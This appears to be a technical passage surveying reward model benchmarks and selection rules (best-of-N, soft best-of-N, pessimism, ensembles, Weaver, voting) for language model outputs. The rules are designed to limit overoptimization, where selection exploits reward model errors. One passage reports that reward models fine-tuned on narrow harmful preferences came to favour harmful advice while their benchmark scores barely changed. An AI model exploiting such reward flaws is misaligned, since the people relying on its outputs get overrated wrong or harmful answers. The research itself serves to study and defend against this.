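Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to predict γ, because the designs that predicted it best predicted PPO results less well than some others did. One design had an r² of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, for which another design exceeded 0.83. For best-of-N, requiring the right answers to outrank every wrong one remained a good test.

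A smaller check with nine reward models and best-of-16 selection extended the results to code, where a benchmark design with three right and three wrong answers predicted selection better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, the reward models' rankings by benchmark accuracy and by selection agreed moderately well, with a rank correlation above 0.6, but r² was not statistically significant.

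### Personal and cultural preferences

A general benchmark may not predict how well a reward model serves people who want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions where the points the asker wanted covered were known. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human raters scored both kinds highly for accuracy and helpfulness, but only the first kind highly for meeting the asker's wishes. The highest accuracy at choosing the first kind in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash.

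In the main tests, the reward models received no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user's preferences matched what people generally prefer. The 76% figure therefore does not measure how well they adapt to individuals.

Ma and colleagues then had six reward models choose among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small generator. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected answers was 0.26. They present this as strong support for the benchmark because two earlier personal benchmarks reached only 0.09. But a random ordering of six reward models would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time. Each reward model's accuracy is measured precisely, with roughly 1,000 pairs in each subject area, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models.

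The evidence for cultural preferences is stronger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CARB in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. The benchmark has 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each with four answers, one of them right. They also used 20 reward models to select from 16 answers to each question on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge. The models' CARB scores correlated strongly with how well the selected answers did, while their scores on a machine-translated version of the original RewardBench correlated only weakly.

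The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on the translated benchmark explained less than 10%. These reward models came from various base models, so a mismatch in lineage does not always prevent a benchmark from predicting the results. The study used a different reinforcement learning method and different tasks from Malik and colleagues, and either could explain why the findings differ.

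### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Reward models | N | Tasks | Link between benchmark and best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | 16 | Seven general test sets | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | 64 | Two mathematics test sets | Weak for the original RewardBench, strong for varied wrong answers |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 16 | Personal questions | Rank correlation of 0.26 |
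| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | 16 | Three cultural test sets | Strong for CARB, weak for a translated general benchmark |

These figures depend heavily on which reward models a study includes. Calculated from the published scores of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used in both experiments, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without the three models trained on reversed labels. For PPO, leaving out those three changes the correlation from 0.72 to −0.72. Almost any benchmark can separate working reward models from broken ones, but an operator usually has to choose among several good ones.

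*R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning, and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs also fell in a narrow range, from 73% to 76%. That accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning. A score that also checked whether the reasoning was sound correlated at 0.95.

How well a benchmark predicts selection also depends on how closely it matches the task. The translated RewardBench covers general skills, so its failure to predict results on cultural questions is unsurprising. None of the four studies measured selection from more than 64 candidates as its main outcome, so their correlations are weak evidence about larger N. Accuracy at larger N depends on the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, which a benchmark with four answers per prompt barely tests.

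### Building a test for selection

An operator who already has a generator should ideally test reward models on that generator's answers, because a good benchmark score may reflect skills that selection does not need. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares small reward models for questions about images, and the one that chose best among 16 answers scored worst on a recent benchmark. In a pilot by Landesberg with four answers per prompt from a single generator, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but selecting with it achieved 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2% is very uncertain.

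One large pool of answers per prompt is enough to estimate accuracy at many values of N, and a formula can replace the repeated drawing of random subsets. If the pool holds M answers and the reward model ranks them from 1 (highest) to M, the answer at rank r wins best-of-N on a random subset with probability

C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions made under written rules, uses this formula with M = 16. For N = 4, the top answer wins 25% of the time and the second 20%. Adding up these probabilities for the correct answers gives the expected accuracy.

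The formula can also be used to choose which answers to label. In a pool of 256, the winner of best-of-64 is among the 16 highest-scored answers 99% of the time, so labelling those 16 instead of the whole pool is enough to estimate accuracy at N = 64. Labelling a random sample of the remaining answers as well would show the generator's accuracy without selection, and so how much the reward model improves on it.

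Reading the wrong answers among those 16 can show whether they share a feature, such as a missing final answer or a confident guess. If they do, the reward model probably has a flaw that an average score can hide, even if it is severe. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences. Two of them then preferred harmful advice in 86–97% of new pairs, although their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points.

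## Selection rules that allow for reward model error

An operator often can't change the reward model, but can still choose how to use its scores to select an output. Best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest score, so a single overrated candidate can be chosen over better ones. Other rules put less weight on the top score, combine several verifiers, or count how many candidates reach the same answer.

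### One overrated answer among eight

Suppose an operator asks a generator how many two-digit primes there are. The correct answer is 21, and a natural mistake is to answer 25, the number of primes below 100. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Final answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | no | 0.40 |
| 2 | 21 | yes | 0.80 |
| 3 | 25 | no | 0.30 |
| 4 | 21 | yes | 0.60 |
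| 5 | 20 | no | 0.95 |
| 6 | 25 | no | 0.35 |
| 7 | 21 | yes | 0.70 |
| 8 | 25 | no | 0.20 |

Soft best-of-N, an alternative to best-of-N, picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N.

| Rule | Returns 21 | Returns 25 | Returns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
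| Majority voting | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Score-weighted voting | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-8, λ = 0 | 38% | 50% | 13% |
| Soft best-of-8, λ = 3 | 48% | 20% | 33% |
| Soft best-of-8, λ = 10 | 25% | 1% | 74% |

Weighted voting selects the correct answer, 21, because one wrong answer has a high score and the other has many votes, but neither has both. The weighted total is 2.10 for the answer 21, 1.25 for 25 and 0.95 for 20. Soft best-of-N does better than best-of-N in this example, but no value of λ raises its accuracy above 48%.

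### What softer selection changes

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse soft best-of-N after replacing each score with the answer's position u in the generator's score ranking, from 0 to 1. They prove that its KL divergence from the generator is at most

log(N / (1 + (N − 1)exp(−λ))).

This never exceeds λ, however large N becomes, whereas the divergence of best-of-N keeps growing. The bound is loose, since the actual divergence is about 1.3 at λ = 10 and very large N.

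With a very large pool, soft best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by λ × exp(λu)/(exp(λ) − 1). For large λ and high-scoring answers, this factor is almost the same as that for best-of-N with N = λ, so soft best-of-N with λ = 50 and thousands of candidates behaves much like best-of-50. Its main advantage on ranked scores is that adding candidates does little further harm. Its best result is close to that of best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

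Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret relative to the best possible answers. It is at most

√ε(λ) × (√C₁ + √C₂) + log(C₂)/λ,

plus a term that vanishes as N grows. C₂ is one divided by the probability that the generator writes one of the truly best answers, and C₁ is the same for the answers with the highest score. The error term is

ε(λ) = (1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × error²)).

The error measure in the first term rises from the average squared error at small λ to the largest squared error at large λ. A high λ therefore makes the second term smaller but makes the first depend mostly on rare, large errors. Suppose the error is 0.5 on 1% of answers and zero on the rest, and C₁ and C₂ are both 5. For very large N, the bound is 0.62 at λ = 10 but 2.24 for best-of-N. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing because quality lies between 0 and 1. For long written answers, C₁ and C₂ can be so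 large that the bound is uninformative at any λ.

Aminian and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo generator on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and measured harmlessness with a language model judge. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the loss. But softer selection could not supply the information that the weak reward model lacked. Harmlessness stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 under every setting, compared with a range of roughly 0.50 to 0.85 for a strong reward model.

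### Choosing how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for setting λ or N. It works in three steps:

1. Collect answers that have both a reward model score and a measurement of true quality, for instance from a more expensive judge.
2. Convert the scores to positions between 0 and 1.
3. Find the setting at which slightly harder selection would neither raise nor lower average quality.

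In soft best-of-N, raising λ improves quality while quality and position are positively correlated among the selected answers. It stops helping when the correlation reaches zero, and it reduces quality if the correlation becomes negative.

The procedure can also tune best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N in which the number of candidates is one plus a Poisson random variable. When scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for the same average score.

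In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of one text and reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% higher quality than best-of-N. They also tested small reward models trained on noisy labels from a gold model. Tuning again avoided the decline in quality, and where selection never helped, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

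HedgeTune relies on quality having at most one peak, which is not true for every pattern of errors. It also produces one setting for all prompts in the calibration data. In robot simulations, Khattar and colleagues found that no single λ was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. They describe the benefit of softer selection as modest.

### Limiting the influence of rare answers

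Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism, a selection rule that limits how much more likely any answer can become. Scores lie between 0 and R, and a constant β sets the degree of caution:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off τ at which the weights w = max(0, (score − τ)/β) average exactly 1.
3. Go through a set of N sampled answers, accept each with probability w/M, where M = (R − τ)/β is the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted. If none passes, return one further sample.

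In the eight-candidate example, β = 0.2 puts the cut-off at 0.37. The correct answer then gets 62% of the total weight, the overrated answer 36% and the common mistake 2%. This split is better than soft best-of-N achieves at any λ, because the weight rises in proportion to the distance above the cut-off instead of exponentially.

No weight can exceed R/β + 1, which is 6 when R = 1 and β = 0.2. An overrated answer that the generator produces once in 500 attempts therefore has at most a 1.2% chance of being selected, however large N is. If that answer had the top score, best-of-1,000 would return it 86% of the time. With exponential weights on the raw scores, a weight could approach exp(R/β), which is 148 for the same R and β.

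The weights maximise the average score minus a penalty of β/2 × (C′ − 1). C′ is the probability of an answer being returned divided by its probability under the generator, averaged over the returned answers. The average error among the returned answers is at most ε√C′, where ε² is the average squared error in the generator's output, so penalising C′ limits the harm errors can do.

If C is the coverage coefficient of the comparator, the better way of answering used as a benchmark, the regret is at most a constant times

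ε√C + βC + ε²/β

once N exceeds a multiple of R/β, up to a logarithmic factor. N does not appear in this expression, so extra candidates cannot weaken the guarantee. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which matches the lower limit for any selection rule. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10, the best β is about 0.003. If β is ten times too large or too small, one of the terms grows tenfold. Actual quality can still fall with N if it starts above the guaranteed level.

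As N grew on GSM8K with OpenAssistant's reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β kept improving. The table shows each rule's percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer, using up to 8,192 candidate answers from Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
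|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

Pessimism helps most clearly on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. With the Llama reward model, it matches best-of-N on all three tests. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other tests. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but did not choose the best N for best-of-N. They expect pessimism to help more on tasks with finer grades of quality, since best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

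### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues object that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it restrains good unusual answers as much as bad ones. Their method, which they call caution, adjusts each candidate's score separately:

1. Sample one answer to each training prompt from the generator. These answers need no labels.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's hidden state for these answers.
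3. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predicted and the actual hidden state. A large difference indicates an unfamiliar answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the score and return the candidate with the highest result.

Step 3 takes about as much computation as scoring the answer. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts, not on prompts from the other two test sets in the table. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates from Llama 3.2 3B.

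| Test set | Score only | Penalty only | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination also beat best-of-N at its best N, 82.6% to 79.3%. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model's score, so including the score made selection worse even after the correction. An operator who used the GSM8K setting everywhere would have needed labels to notice this.

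The method works at several penalty strengths. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, accuracy was 71.2% without the penalty and 76.0%, 80.2% and 81.0% when the penalty's share of the combined score was 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The choice of features matters more. At a share of 0.8, a predictor trained to match a random network's features reached only 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the hidden states more accurately but led to worse selections, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar states well.

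Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the two examples described earlier, the penalty moved the long, wrong solution from 1st to 996th place out of 1,000 and the short, correct one from 976th to 1st. A simple format check might produce some of the same gain.

### Averaging several reward models

Another approach is to score each candidate with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, the lowest score and the penalized average showed no overoptimization. The plain average showed overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

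These experiments used a gold reward model as the measure of quality, and the ensemble members shared much of their training. To see why that matters, suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of its own. The error of an average of m models has variance

shared variance + own variance/m.

Suppose quality and error are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single reward model then selects an answer 1.25 standard deviations above average quality from 16 candidates. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 1.61. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five gives 1.40, and averaging infinitely many gives only 1.44.

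*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that penalizing disagreement between reward models does not help against errors they share. The paper cites a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that shared errors remain in ensembles. Ensembles work better when their members differ before reward model training, for example because they start from different base models.

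### Weighting weak verifiers

A plain average also gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduced Weaver, which uses very few labels to estimate how much to trust each verifier. Weaver first turns all scores into accept-or-reject votes and discards the least informative verifiers. It then estimates p, the share of correct answers, from labels on 1% of the questions.

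The remaining step uses agreement between verifiers. Let t and f be a verifier's true and false positive rates. If two verifiers err independently, given whether the answer is correct, then

P(both accept) − P(first accepts) × P(second accepts) = p(1 − p)(t₁ − f₁)(t₂ − f₂).

The left side can be computed without labels. Three verifiers give three such equations in three unknown values of t − f, and these equations have a unique solution if the verifiers are better than chance. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then determines its t and f separately. Weaver fits these relationships for all pairs of verifiers at once.

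Finally, Weaver combines the votes with Bayes' rule. As with a single verifier, each acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). One acceptance by a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 therefore outweighs five by verifiers with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 33 reward models and judges, using 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The average also includes two general-knowledge tests.

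| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| pass@100 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have given. Ordinary supervised weights could also beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but only with labels for the whole dataset. With labels for 1% of the data, their accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

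The gain may not carry over to other settings. In Iyengar's test of the same kind of score, accuracy on GPQA was only about 43%. The independence assumption is also doubtful. If two verifiers tend to accept the same wrong answers, they agree more often than independent ones would, and the equations overestimate the accuracy of both. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They also explored fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but this relied on the observed share of correct answers, which an operator would not normally know.

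Running dozens of verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the computation for checking by up to 99.97%, though the test questions came from the same datasets as its training data.

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) use a simpler method in *Multi-Agent Verification*. They prompt several language models to check different aspects of an answer, such as its calculations or units, and return the candidate with the most approvals. With 16 candidates, the method beat a reward model on MATH for seven of eight generators and on MMLU-Pro for all eight. But on HumanEval with Gemma 2 9B, it scored 32%, compared with 51% for the reward model. It also needs labelled questions in each subject to choose which checks to use. In Saad-Falcon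 and colleagues' tests, it averaged 71.6%, slightly below majority voting.

### When votes beat the top score

Agreement among the candidates is evidence that does not depend on the reward model. If one final answer has probability a and another has a higher probability b, the chance that majority voting returns the first is at most

exp(−N(√b − √a)²),

as *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows. If the correct answer is the most common one, voting therefore becomes almost certain to find it. If not, voting becomes almost certain to miss it. With a correct answer at 30% and a wrong one at 40%, the chance of success is at most 49% with 100 candidates and below 0.1% with 1,000.

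Score-weighted voting can correct some of these failures. With many candidates, it returns the answer with the highest product of probability and average score, so an overrated answer that appears once in 500 attempts gets almost no weight, even with the top score. But a common wrong answer can outvote a rarer correct one even if every score is accurate. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 20% and a score of 1, and a partly correct one has a probability of 50% and a score of 0.5. The products are 0.20 and 0.25, so voting returns the second answer, while best-of-N would return the first. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that this kind of failure can persist however many candidates the system draws.

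Reward model scores are not always the best weights for votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that when independent voters choose between two answers, the best weight for a voter with accuracy x is proportional to log(x/(1 − x)). A voter who is right 90% of the time should therefore count more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. For repeated samples from one generator, with no other information to tell them apart, equal weights are best. A reward model can improve on equal weights only if its scores carry information about which samples are correct.

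*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) measured when a verifier beats voting. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning, and the tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, which requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The verifier was a second language model trained to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the final answer. Its score was the average log probability of the reasoning, given that answer.

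Korman drew 32 candidates per question and kept only questions with both correct and incorrect candidates. The table separates these questions by whether the correct candidates were in the minority or the majority.

| Task and group | Questions | Verifier's top score | Majority voting | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, minority correct | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, majority correct | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
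| GSM8K, minority correct | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, majority correct | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K overall, the verifier scored 76.5% and voting 75.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The verifier beat voting by 19 points on questions where correct answers were in the minority, but trailed it by 7 where they were in the majority. At those rates, the verifier is the better choice only if correct answers are in the minority on more than about 27% of the mixed questions, and in this test the share was 30%.

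Voting could still succeed on some Countdown questions when only a minority of candidates were correct, because the wrong answers were scattered. The verifier's large advantage on Countdown may not carry over to other tasks, because Countdown's final answers are complete arithmetic expressions, which reveal much more about the reasoning than a single number does. Simply picking the candidate with the shortest reasoning achieved 86.9% on Countdown, compared with 96.9% for the verifier and 75.3% for voting.

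### The error on an individual prompt

The best setting for each of these rules depends on the prompt. Tuning InferenceTimePessimism requires ε and C for that prompt, and tuning soft best-of-N requires knowing how far to trust the highest scores on it. The choice between a vote and the top score depends on whether the correct answer is common among the candidates. Weaver's estimates of t and f are averages over many questions, so they can be wrong for any one question.

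Operators seldom have such information unless they label answers to the prompt itself, and then they could return a correct one. Unfamiliarity, disagreement between reward models and a narrow vote are only rough substitutes, because all three can miss a common mistake. Gui and colleagues present their check on the highest-scoring answers as an audit to run before deployment, because it requires independent verification of true quality.

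An audit of this kind can find a setting that works well on average, but using one setting for all prompts gives lower quality than matching the setting to each prompt. For example, if the earlier reward model, which gives one poor answer in 500 the top score, has this flaw on only half of the prompts, the best single N is about 100, with an average quality of 1.52. If the operator could tell which prompts were affected, using 50 candidates on those and 1,000 on the rest would raise the average to 1.82.
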